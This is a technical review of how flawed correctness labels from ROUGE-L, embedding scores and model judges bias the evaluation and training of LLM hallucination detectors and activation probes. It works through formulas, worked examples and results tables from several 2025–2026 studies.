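When a model is very accurate, most of the answers labeled "incorrect" are correct answers that were wrongly rejected, so a good detector looks almost useless. Therefore, even when labeling errors are independent, a researcher can safely compare two detectors on the same answers, but not one detector's results across two models.

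Santilli and colleagues describe this case inconsistently. They call the measured AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in the main text, but correctly describe it as biased toward 0.5 in the appendix. This bias does not change the expected ranking of the detectors.

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for a grader that flips each label with probability *p*:

$$\text{measured AUROC}=(1-2p)\,A+p$$

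This is the first formula with *P* = *N* = 1 − *p*. Random flips produce equal values of *P* and *N* only when half of the answers are correct, and the appendix mentions a "class balance assumption". The assumption matters for the paper's own data. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, some of the models were right about 94% of the time. If a grader flipped 5% of those labels, almost half of its "incorrect" labels would be wrong. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.66, whereas the simple formula predicts 0.77.

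### Errors that follow the detector's scores

Correlated errors can do much more damage. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and length has nothing to do with whether they are right:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 |

A detector that only flags long answers has an AUROC of 0.50 against the true labels. Suppose the grader labels every wrong answer and every long correct answer "incorrect", much as a ROUGE-L cut-off would. Only the 40 short correct answers are still labelled "correct", and 50 of the 60 answers labelled "incorrect" are long. Against these labels, the length detector has an AUROC of 0.92. A detector that ignores length falls from its true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.60, as the formula for independent errors predicts, and now ranks well below the length detector.

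Measured AUROC is too high when the grader tends to reject correct answers that the detector rates as likely hallucinations, or to accept wrong answers that the detector rates as likely correct. The opposite pattern makes it too low. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the size of the effect depends on how many labels are wrong and on how much the detector's ranking of mislabelled answers differs from its ranking of the rest.

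Ilia and Aziz compared seven uncertainty methods under human labels and under automatic graders of varying quality. Under the worst graders (F1 below 0.3 against human labels), the best method lost the most AUROC, while the worst method lost very little or appeared to improve. The worst method also rose from last place to between second and fourth. Independent grading errors would also lower the best method's AUROC the most, but they could cause the worst method's rise in rank only through sampling noise.

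### Length as a shared cause

Santilli and colleagues looked for correlated errors by changing the grader while keeping the answers and the detectors' scores the same. Four models with about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answered questions from TriviaQA, NQ-open, SQuAD and SimpleQA. Seven kinds of grader, some with several cut-offs, labelled the answers. The scores came from eight uncertainty methods, including two probes, and from two baselines, the number of tokens and the number of characters in each answer.

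The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. To find out which rankings to trust, the researchers compared the graders with four human labels for each of 450 answers. The table gives the range of kappas across the four sets of labels, and the rank correlation between each grader's labels and answer length in tokens. A negative correlation means longer answers were less likely to pass.

| Grader (cut-off) | Kappa with people | Correlation with length |
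|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, overlap of single words (0.1) | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L (0.1) | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L (0.3) | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L (0.5) | 0.00 | −0.5 |
| Token F1 (0.3) | 0.17–0.21 | −0.6 |
| BERTScore (0.8) | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| SentenceBERT (0.9) | 0.00 | −0.4 |
| SentenceBERT (0.4) | 0.47–0.50 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L recall (1.0) | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore (0.5) | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
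| Model judge, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |

AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts are factually consistent, agreed with people as well as the much larger judge did. The three graders that agreed best with people are also the three whose labels were almost unrelated to length.

No single ROUGE-L cut-off would have worked well on both datasets. On TriviaQA, a cut-off of 0.1 gave kappas of 0.41 to 0.47, while a cut-off of 0.3 gave kappas below 0.10. The order reversed on SimpleQA, where 0.3 gave kappas of 0.38 to 0.48 and 0.1 gave 0.10 to 0.13.

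Several of the detectors also depend on answer length. Sequence probability, the product of an answer's token probabilities, had a rank correlation of −0.9 with length, compared with 0.3 for perplexity, which averages over the tokens. A grader that fails long answers therefore makes sequence probability look like a good detector.

The effect is clearest in the length baselines, which were competitive with the real detection methods under word-overlap and embedding graders but came last under AlignScore and the model judge. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the same interaction may explain why an earlier benchmark, LM-Polygraph, ranked sequence probability so highly.

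Length is the easiest shared cause to measure, but other factors could also affect both the detector's score and the label. Rare words, for example, could raise a model's uncertainty and reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. Writing style could influence both a model's stated confidence and the grade another model gives its answer.

The study gives strong evidence against the length-biased graders but less direct evidence that the judge's ranking is right. All 450 human-labelled answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, and none were from SQuAD. The judge was a larger model from the same family, so its high kappa doesn't show how well it graded Falcon or Mistral. The study also doesn't compare the rankings with one computed from human labels.

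### ROUGE-L against a model judge

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a larger set of questions in *The Illusion of Progress*. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and were not given the SQuAD passages that contain the answers. The researchers labelled the answers in two ways, using ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Both methods treated refusals as failures. The judge had a rule for this, while ROUGE-L scored refusals low because they share few words with the reference answer.

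The detectors were perplexity, semantic entropy, a length-normalised entropy and three measures of how spread out the model's internal activations are (EigenScore, eRank and LogDet). Janiak and colleagues also tested three baselines: the length of the answer, the mean length of ten sampled answers, and the spread of those ten lengths. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-open, with no example answers in the prompt:

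| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Rank | Judge's labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 1 | 0.634 | 6 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 2 | 0.678 | 2 |
| Mean length of ten samples | 0.890 | 3 | 0.643 | 5 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 4 | 0.669 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 5 | 0.584 | 7 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 6 | 0.729 | 1 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 7 | 0.645 | 4 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 8 | 0.508 | 9 |
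| Spread of lengths | 0.516 | 9 | 0.512 | 8 |

Under ROUGE-L, counting the words beats every detector. Under the judge, semantic entropy rises from sixth place to first.

ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers and the judge accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four in five of the answers that the judge accepted. If the judge was right and ROUGE-L's mistakes were unrelated to the detectors' scores, *P* + *N* − 1 would be at most 0.66, and the formula for independent errors would give perplexity a score of at most 0.556 under ROUGE-L. Perplexity scored 0.852. Independent errors can only pull a score toward 0.5, so a much higher score under the worse grader is strong evidence that the grader's errors are correlated with the detector's scores.

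The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 45.9%, comes from the perplexity row, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The 45.9% is the drop of 0.268 divided by the lower score. Dividing it by the original ROUGE-L score gives 31%. Another table in the same paper does use the ROUGE-L score as the denominator. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

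Perplexity on Mistral is also an extreme case. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
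| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

When the labels come from the judge instead of ROUGE-L, all six detectors do worse on Mistral, but three do better on Llama, by varying amounts. The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is therefore too broad. Llama's labels also changed less than Mistral's. On NQ-open, ROUGE-L labeled 24.2% of Llama's answers correct, and the judge labeled 43.2% correct.

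### How good is the evidence for the judge?

Janiak and colleagues justify using the judge with their 200 human-labelled answers, all from Mistral. They deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. If the judge is usually right when the two disagree, this selection makes ROUGE-L's kappa of 0.14 much lower than it would be on ordinary answers. The two graders must have agreed on some of the sample, because each flagged 95.7% of the hallucinations. If they had disagreed on every answer, only one of them could have flagged each hallucination.

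The gap between 7.8% and 39.0% comes from the full dataset, so the choice of sample doesn't explain it. The two graders disagreed on at least 31% of Mistral's NQ-open answers. When they disagreed, the judge was usually right according to the human labels, which cover only one model and one dataset.

The text and the table are inconsistent about what was wrong with ROUGE-L. In the table, its precision in flagging hallucinations was only 0.401. In the published version, this is described as low precision in one paragraph, but the next paragraph has ROUGE showing "high precision" and missing many critical errors. The table must be closer to the truth, since ROUGE-L's recall was 0.957 and its accuracy figures are far too low. Most of its mistakes in this sample were good answers that it rejected.

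The cut-off probably caused much of the trouble. Without it, ROUGE-L scores separated the answers the judge marked correct from those it marked incorrect with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, better than BERTScore, BLEU and the other two automatic scores that Janiak and colleagues tried.

### Example answers and the length baselines

Putting five example answers in the prompt brought the two sets of labels closer together. Mistral's accuracy on NQ-open rose from 7.8% to 20.9% under ROUGE-L but fell slightly under the judge, from 39.0% to 35.8%. The examples had mainly taught Mistral to write in the style of the references. With ROUGE-L rejecting fewer correct answers, the gap between semantic entropy's AUROCs under the two labels shrank by about two-thirds, from 0.107 to 0.038, and perplexity's gap shrank by about a third, from 0.268 to 0.172.

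The length baselines still did fairly well with examples in the prompt when the judge supplied the labels. Averaged over the datasets, the mean length of ten samples scored 0.713 for Mistral, ahead of every detector except semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, the spread of lengths scored 0.751, slightly ahead of EigenScore but behind perplexity (0.784) and semantic entropy (0.773). Length is a useful baseline because several more sophisticated methods fail to beat it, but it never had the highest average score.

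This seems to conflict with the finding by Santilli and colleagues that length baselines came last under model judges. The prompts probably explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary. Janiak and colleagues asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", and their models followed this instruction more often when the answer was right. Wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones. When the models were told to give long answers instead, correct and wrong answers had almost exactly the same average length. Whether length predicts correctness therefore depends on the prompt, and a detector that relies on length may stop working when the prompt changes.

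Some detectors may be measuring little besides length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy's correlations were lower, at 0.44 and 0.63, which fits with its smaller change between graders. But the correlation alone doesn't predict how much a detector's AUROC changes between graders. Perplexity's correlation was 0.84 on Llama, yet its average AUROC there hardly changed.

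In another test, Janiak and colleagues lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating their sentences, which adds no information. On NQ-open, four repetitions raised the AUROC measured against ROUGE from 0.852 to 0.964. A developer who tuned a detector against ROUGE labels could easily mistake such an increase for progress.

### Picking the grader that flatters a method

If the ranking depends on the grader, a researcher can choose a grader that suits a favoured method. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could help by counting how often each of 14 uncertainty methods, including answer length, finished in the top three across their question-answering tests. The first column of figures below uses an average over several model judges, and the second uses whichever grader and settings made each method look best.

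| Method | Top three, average over judges | Top three, most flattering grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the most likely answer (G-NLL) | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| TokenSAR, which weights tokens by relevance | 6.2% | 6.2% |

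Thirteen of the 14 methods improved. Only three methods can finish in the top three at once, so the top-three frequencies for all 14 should add up to about 300%. They add up to 525% when each method is scored with the grader that favors it most.

A researcher who tries a few graders and keeps the one that gives "sensible" results may unintentionally bias the ranking of detectors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats the choice of grader, answer length, cut-offs and the scale of the scores as routine confounders of claims that one method beats another.

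Ielanskyi and colleagues traced some odd results to a widely used software implementation of ROUGE-2 and BLEU, which compare runs of two and four words respectively. The implementation returns zero whenever the answer or the reference is shorter than the run, so when the reference had only one or two words, BLEU gave zero to any answer, right or wrong.

### Averaging over several judges

As a remedy, Ielanskyi and colleagues propose labeling the answers with several model judges, computing each detector's AUROC separately for each judge, and averaging the results. They used models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families with two prompts and different sampling temperatures. Because each verdict takes only a few tokens, all of their judging cost only about $40.

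With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.08 in each direction. That is as large as many published differences between detectors. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit.

These numbers support using several judges, but they don't show that the average is right. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated the spread by drawing AUROCs at random, with replacement, from those of 14 judge runs. Under this procedure, the standard deviation of the average must fall with the square root of the number of draws, so four draws halve it whether or not the judges make the same mistakes. The figures measure how close the average of a few runs comes to the average of all 14. If the judges in all 14 runs tend to accept the same fluent wrong answers, averaging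 won't remove that error.

Averaging the AUROCs also doesn't undo the shrinkage toward 0.5 caused by label errors. Suppose half of the answers are correct and three judges each flip 10% of the labels independently. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74 under each judge, and therefore also on average. If the researcher instead takes a majority vote on each answer, only 2.8% of the labels are wrong and the detector scores 0.78. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that the two procedures are not equivalent. Averaging the AUROCs shows how much the result depends on the judge, while voting gives better labels if the judges' errors are mostly independent.

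Using several judges also helps find bad questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA answers on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious problems with most of the reference answers. One question asked which Canadian-born actor had played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The accepted answers for "Sutherland" were names for the Scottish county rather than the actor.

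### When the judge and the detector share mistakes

Model judges remove most of the length bias, but their errors could be correlated with the detector's. Detectors often use the answering model's probabilities or its rating of its own answer, and a judge trained on similar data may make the same factual errors as that model.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and 10 of the 40 wrong ones repeat a common misconception. A detector marks 50 of the correct answers and all 10 misconceptions as reliable, and the rest as unreliable. Its true AUROC is 0.79. A judge from a related model labels the 10 misconceptions as correct but makes no other errors. With the judge's labels, the detector's AUROC rises to 0.93. A second detector, built in a different way, has a true AUROC of 0.85, but it drops to 0.80 with the judge's labels and now ranks below the first.

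The judge in this example agrees with people on 90% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.78. That is nearly as high as the agreement between the human annotators in the study by Janiak and colleagues, so a good kappa does not protect against this problem. A reliable reference answer offers more protection, because the judge can compare the answer with the reference instead of relying on what it learned in training.

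There is little evidence of such inflation. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) checks for self-grading bias using 200 answers each from Gemini Flash and GPT-4o. The judge's kappa with one annotator was 0.97 for Gemini's answers and 0.98 for GPT-4o's, and its kappa with the other was 0.92 and 0.93, respectively. The judge was therefore about equally accurate on both models' answers.

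The check doesn't show whether the few remaining errors fell on answers that a detector rated as reliable, but there were too few errors to change the results much. In a balanced dataset, each 1% of wrong labels can move an AUROC by about 0.02 at most. The judge disagreed with an annotator on 1% to 4% of the answers, so the AUROC could shift by at most 0.02 to 0.08, and only if every disputed label were wrong and fell where it would change the AUROC most. Label errors could still account for small differences between detectors, such as those among the five detectors based on token probabilities in the same study, which all scored 0.60 or 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA.

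Feng and colleagues found clearer signs that judges' errors are not random, although they were comparing confidence rules by Brier score. They examined 48 combinations, each consisting of two rules and a group of answers. When the judge scored answers on a five-level scale, its consistent errors pushed against the result from human labels in 29 combinations with DeepSeek as the judge and in 21 with a MiniMax model. The number was only 4 with either model when the judge just chose a category of error and a fixed table converted it into a score, so changing what the judge had to decide helped more than changing the model.

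*Position* (2026), which argues that uncertainty methods amount to clustering, objects to the whole method on the more basic ground that nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be. Researchers use correctness as a substitute, so if the judge of correctness is unreliable, any evaluation of the detector is too. This objection applies less to someone who only wants to catch wrong answers, since correctness is then the real target.

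Tasks that a program can check avoid the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, where tests decide whether code works, and COLLIE, where a program checks whether a text meets constraints on its form. On COLLIE, most judges failed to reproduce the detector ranking from the exact labels. Only the largest judges came close, and only with a modified prompt. The original prompt asked whether the answer meant the same as the expected one, but a text can satisfy COLLIE's constraints and mean something different. The judges therefore failed partly because the prompt gave them the wrong criterion, so this result doesn't show that they do as badly on trivia.

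With exact labels, the best detector also depended on the task. Ielanskyi and colleagues combined their results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, by treating each dataset and model as a game between two detectors. EigenScore and G-NLL did well on code, but no method led everywhere. The researchers also ran two tests that need no correctness label. One checks whether uncertainty rises on unanswerable questions, and the other checks whether it rises as more of the words in a source text are shuffled. Length normalisation helped on the shuffled texts, though it hurt performance almost everywhere else. A detector can pass both tests and still miss a confident wrong answer to an ordinary question.

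## How the label changes what a probe appears to detect

For most detectors, a flawed label changes only how well they appear to perform. But researchers use labels to train probes as well as to evaluate them, so a flawed label can also change what a probe detects.

### How researchers build a correctness probe

While a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. To build a probe, a researcher chooses a layer and a token, often the last token of the answer, and records the list *h* for each answer. A grader labels the answers. The researcher then fits a linear classifier to some of them and tests it on the rest. The usual classifier is logistic regression, which gives each number in *h* a weight, adds a constant *b* and turns the total into a probability:

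$$\Pr(\text{labelled correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

A simpler method takes the difference between two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the activations for questions that a model gets right, do the same for those it gets wrong, and subtract:

$$w=\mu_{\text{correct}}-\mu_{\text{incorrect}}$$

The further an activation lies in the direction *w*, the higher its score.

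Some label errors barely change this direction. Let *P* and *N* again be the shares of "correct" and "incorrect" labels that are right, and suppose that mislabelled answers have the same average activations as other answers that are equally right or wrong. The group labelled correct then has the mean *Pμ*<sub>correct</sub> + (1 − *P*)*μ*<sub>incorrect</sub>, and the group labelled incorrect has the mean (1 − *N*)*μ*<sub>correct</sub> + *Nμ*<sub>incorrect</sub>. The difference between them is (*P* + *N* − 1)*w*, which has the same direction as *w* whenever *P* + *N* is above 1. With enough data, the probe therefore ranks answers as it would have with perfect labels.

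Errors that follow some property of the answer do change the direction. Suppose the activation has only two numbers. One is 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one, and the other is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take the 100 answers from the earlier length example, in which half of the 80 correct answers and half of the 20 wrong ones are short. With sound labels, *w* is (0, 1), and the probe ignores length. If the grader rejects every long answer, *w* becomes (0.83, 0.33), and length counts two and a half times as much as correctness. On new answers with the same mix, the AUROCs are as follows:

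| Training labels | Tested on sound labels | Tested on flawed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Flawed | 0.75 | 1.00 |

When the training and test labels are both flawed, the probe looks perfect because it predicts the grader's verdicts perfectly, and the score does not reveal the problem. A perfect probe tested on flawed labels looks mediocre, which could lead a researcher to conclude that the model holds little information about correctness. Training on flawed labels and testing on sound ones gives an accurate score for that probe, but does not show that better training labels would have raised the score to 1.00 with the same activations.

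Sound labels in both places remove these errors, but the probe may still rely on something that is only correlated with correctness. If a model is usually right about geography and wrong about sport, a probe can score well by detecting the topic.

### Two probes that differ only in their labels

Santilli and colleagues provide the clearest real example. They trained two probes with the same kind of classifier on the same activations, but used labels from ROUGE-L for one and from a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, for the other. The table gives rank correlations with the probes' scores. A higher score means a higher predicted chance that the answer is correct.

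| | ROUGE-trained probe | Judge-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Sequence probability | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| ROUGE-L labels, cut-off 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ROUGE-L recall labels, cut-off 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| AlignScore labels | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Judge's labels | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The other probe | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The ROUGE-trained probe mostly detects answer length. Its scores are more similar to sequence probability, which also falls as answers get longer, than to any of the correctness labels. The judge-trained probe's scores don't correlate with length, so the activations did contain information about correctness that the ROUGE-trained probe did not learn to detect.

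The paper names the probe "RougeL-F1>0.5" in its figures, but its appendix defines the labels by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 0.5. The figures are almost certainly right. Recall doesn't fall when an answer gets longer, so a probe trained on recall labels would be unlikely to score short answers higher. Its scores should also have some correlation with recall labels, but the measured correlation is 0.0. Anyone who repeats the experiment using the appendix's definition would probably get a much better probe.

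The judge-trained probe has a modest correlation of 0.4 with the judge's labels, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73 if half the answers were correct. The same judge supplied the training labels, so the probe may have learned some of the judge's mistakes. The probe's correlation with AlignScore, which was not used to train it, is slightly lower at 0.3.

Few other studies retrain a probe under different labels. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) did so with Qwen-3-8B on three question-answering datasets, using labels from ROUGE, AlignScore and a Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite judge. Training on the judge's labels consistently gave the highest AUROC. This agrees with Santilli and colleagues' result, but the comparison is only fair if the test labels don't come from the same judge. In the worked example, each kind of training label gives the best result when the test labels are of the same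 kind.

Rescoring a finished probe is also rare. In the audit described earlier, fixing two of a judge's labels left a probe's AUROC at 0.962. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that its stored labels marked some correct answers as incorrect. Correcting them lowered one miss rate from 0.797 to 0.779, the largest change in any reported figure. Two of the probes scored below a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs, so bad labels were not the main problem there.

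The effect can be larger when people and the judge often disagree. A probe in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) predicted what role a model's written reasoning played in its answer, rather than whether the answer was correct. The probe matched the judge on 78.1% of held-out cases, but people agreed with the judge on only 73.8% of a sample of 107. The paper multiplies these rates to estimate that the probe agrees with people 58% of the time. This estimate is slightly too low, because the probe will sometimes agree with people when it disagrees with the judge. With two categories and independent errors, the figure would be 63%. By either estimate, the probe agrees with people much less often than it agrees with the judge.

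No study yet seems to have compared one correctness probe under exact-match, human and judge labels. Some studies have no human labels. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), for example, uses labels from a word-matching heuristic and a Mistral-7B judge, accepting the resulting errors to avoid annotation.

Labelling the full training set by hand may be unnecessary. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 training examples, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of about 48,500. At the pace of the two annotators in the study by Feng and colleagues, double-labelling 160 short answers would take about 7 hours of combined work, and 2,560 would take about 116 hours.

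### Random and answer-dependent errors in training labels

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much bad training labels matter. Its dataset, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers by three models to questions with a source text. People labelled whether the source supported each sentence, and an answer counts as a hallucination if at least one sentence is unsupported.

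Chen and colleagues then made four flawed versions of the training labels. One uses a model judge's verdicts. Two reuse real annotator mistakes: one restores everything that selected annotators got wrong, and the other restores randomly chosen dissenting votes. The last has randomly flipped labels. Chen and colleagues report a 15% error rate for every version, but they also report 74.9% accuracy for the judge, which would mean about 25% errors. The table shows how a fine-tuned Mistral-7B detector performed on clean test labels after training on each version.

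| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Model judge | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Mistakes by selected annotators | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Individual dissenting votes | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

All four kinds of error lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.03. According to the paper's introduction, answer-dependent errors hurt detection significantly, unlike random ones, but according to its results section, there is no significant difference between the two. The F1 scores support the results section. Accuracy fits the introduction better, since it fell by 2.6 to 4.3 points with answer-dependent errors and not at all with random ones.

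Flawed test labels did far more damage. A judge with a few examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.692 on the clean test labels and 0.929 on labels from a similar judge without the examples. The fine-tuned detector, trained on clean labels, rose only from 0.663 to 0.708. A researcher using the flawed labels would have found that the judge with examples led the detector by 0.22, when the gap on the clean labels was 0.03.

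These detectors classify text without using the answering model's activations, so the results apply to probes only indirectly. The results also seem to conflict with the large effect of ROUGE labels on the probe. The likely explanation is that ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5 rejected nearly every correct answer written as a full sentence, and its errors depended on length, which is easy to detect from the activations. The errors in TRIVIA+ were fewer and probably had no such simple pattern. A low error rate in training labels is therefore reassuring only if the errors don't share an obvious property.

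### Where the wrong answers come from

Researchers can avoid grading by giving the model text whose label they already know. This changes what the probe has to detect, because the model is processing someone else's answer.

| Label design | Source of the wrong answers | What else the probe might detect |
|---|---|---|
| True/false statements | Researchers change a true statement | Facts repeated from training, wording, negation |
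| Answers written to be wrong | Another model or an exam writer | The writer's style, answer length |
| The model's own graded answers | The model's own mistakes | Topic, difficulty, length, refusals, the grader's errors |

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) used known labels with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt came with one true and one false answer, and the study tested whether a linear probe could tell them apart.

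| Dataset | AUROC of the linear probe |
|---|---|
| Synthetic true/false statements | 0.998–1.00 |
| HaluEval | 0.997–0.998 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 |

Pairing rules out topic and difficulty as explanations, since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. But the synthetic set has 400 statements about only 78 facts, such as "The capital of France is Paris". The split between training and test data balanced true and false statements but didn't keep all statements about the same fact together. The probe may therefore have recognised facts from its training data, and a near-perfect score doesn't show that it would work on new ones. Aiersilan also reports each probe's score at its best layer, with only 80 test items per dataset, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

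The same design makes some rival detectors fail automatically, because methods that sample new answers to the prompt and measure how much those answers vary can't tell which of two supplied answers is true. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.425 to 0.541. Aiersilan rightly attributes these scores to the test, not the methods, so the gap between probes and sampling here doesn't show that probes are better at catching a model's own mistakes.

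HaluEval has a different weakness. Its wrong answers come from a model that was told to hallucinate, and they may differ from the right answers in style. Aiersilan found that a single number from the network's first block, measuring how widely attention from the answer's last token is spread, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. On the other datasets, the best such number from any of three blocks reached only 0.489 to 0.774. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the source passage when it supports the answer. The invented answers may also be longer or worded differently, which could affect attention in the first block regardless of whether the answers are true.

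Results from Chen and colleagues make the second explanation more likely. When they processed HaluEval answers with DeBERTa, a small separate language model, the invented answers visibly stood apart from the correct ones. Naturally occurring hallucinations in TRIVIA+ and a similar dataset, RAGTruth, did not. The fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, compared with 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged answers by comparing them with the source, scored only 0.825 on HaluEval. A small detector that beats a much stronger judge by this much is probably using clues other than the facts. A probe's 0.998 on HaluEval could come from the same clues.

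### Predicting a mistake from the question alone

A probe that detects a model's mistakes needs labels on that model's own answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues labelled answers from six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but took the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it both there and on other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the text of the question alone, using embeddings from an unrelated model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

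| Test questions | Question text only | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.759–0.852 | 0.734–0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.583–0.723 | 0.680–0.825 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.663–0.710 | 0.732–0.880 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.568–0.638 | 0.586–0.770 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.337–0.528 | 0.782–0.858 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.558–0.598 | 0.499–0.601 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. A more flexible text classifier, described in the appendix, beat it for all six, with AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.898. A classifier can therefore score well on TriviaQA without access to the model's internal state, by using a question's wording to predict how hard it is.

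The other datasets provide better evidence that the activations add information beyond the text. The text classifier did much worse on them, while the probe's AUROC usually stayed well above 0.5. However, the text classifier still beat the probe on the medal questions for Qwen 2.5 7B, although the paper calls the probe the strongest method there, and neither method worked well on GSM8K. A cut-off chosen on TriviaQA also transferred badly. With that cut-off, Llama 3.1 8B's probe classified only 52% of the birth-year questions correctly, despite an AUROC of 0.722.

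The activations may add information about how familiar the subject of the question is to the model. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A. A. Milne's birth year also scored highly, but the model gave 1892 instead of 1882. Such a probe can't recognise an error in a particular answer because it scores the question before the model answers, so a right and a wrong answer would get the same score.

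The labels also counted "I don't know" as incorrect, and these responses had the lowest scores. The probe is therefore partly predicting when a model will decline to answer, which probably raises its AUROC for models that decline often. Leaving these responses out would show how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Medical probes under changes of style and source

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate some of these explanations. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and made two versions of each, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote both versions in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual online writing. Probes on four small models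 used the activations at the end of a prompt asking whether the answer was medically correct.

Unlike Aiersilan, Mishra and colleagues kept all versions of a fact together, in either the training set or the test set. The mean AUROC was 0.775 on new facts in textbook style. Medical questions are harder than questions about capital cities, so the split explains only part of the gap between this score and Aiersilan's near-perfect ones. The table shows how far the mean AUROC fell when one thing changed between training and testing.

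| What changed | Mean fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Source: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Source: MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 0.21 |

The probe clearly doesn't depend on textbook style or on one specialty alone. Whether style or source matters more is less certain, because the drop from a change of style ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 depending on how the layer was chosen. On MedMCQA, the probe was close to guessing, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format made almost no difference (0.559 compared with 0.561). Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how exam writers construct wrong options, but they inferred this by ruling out other causes and didn't test it.

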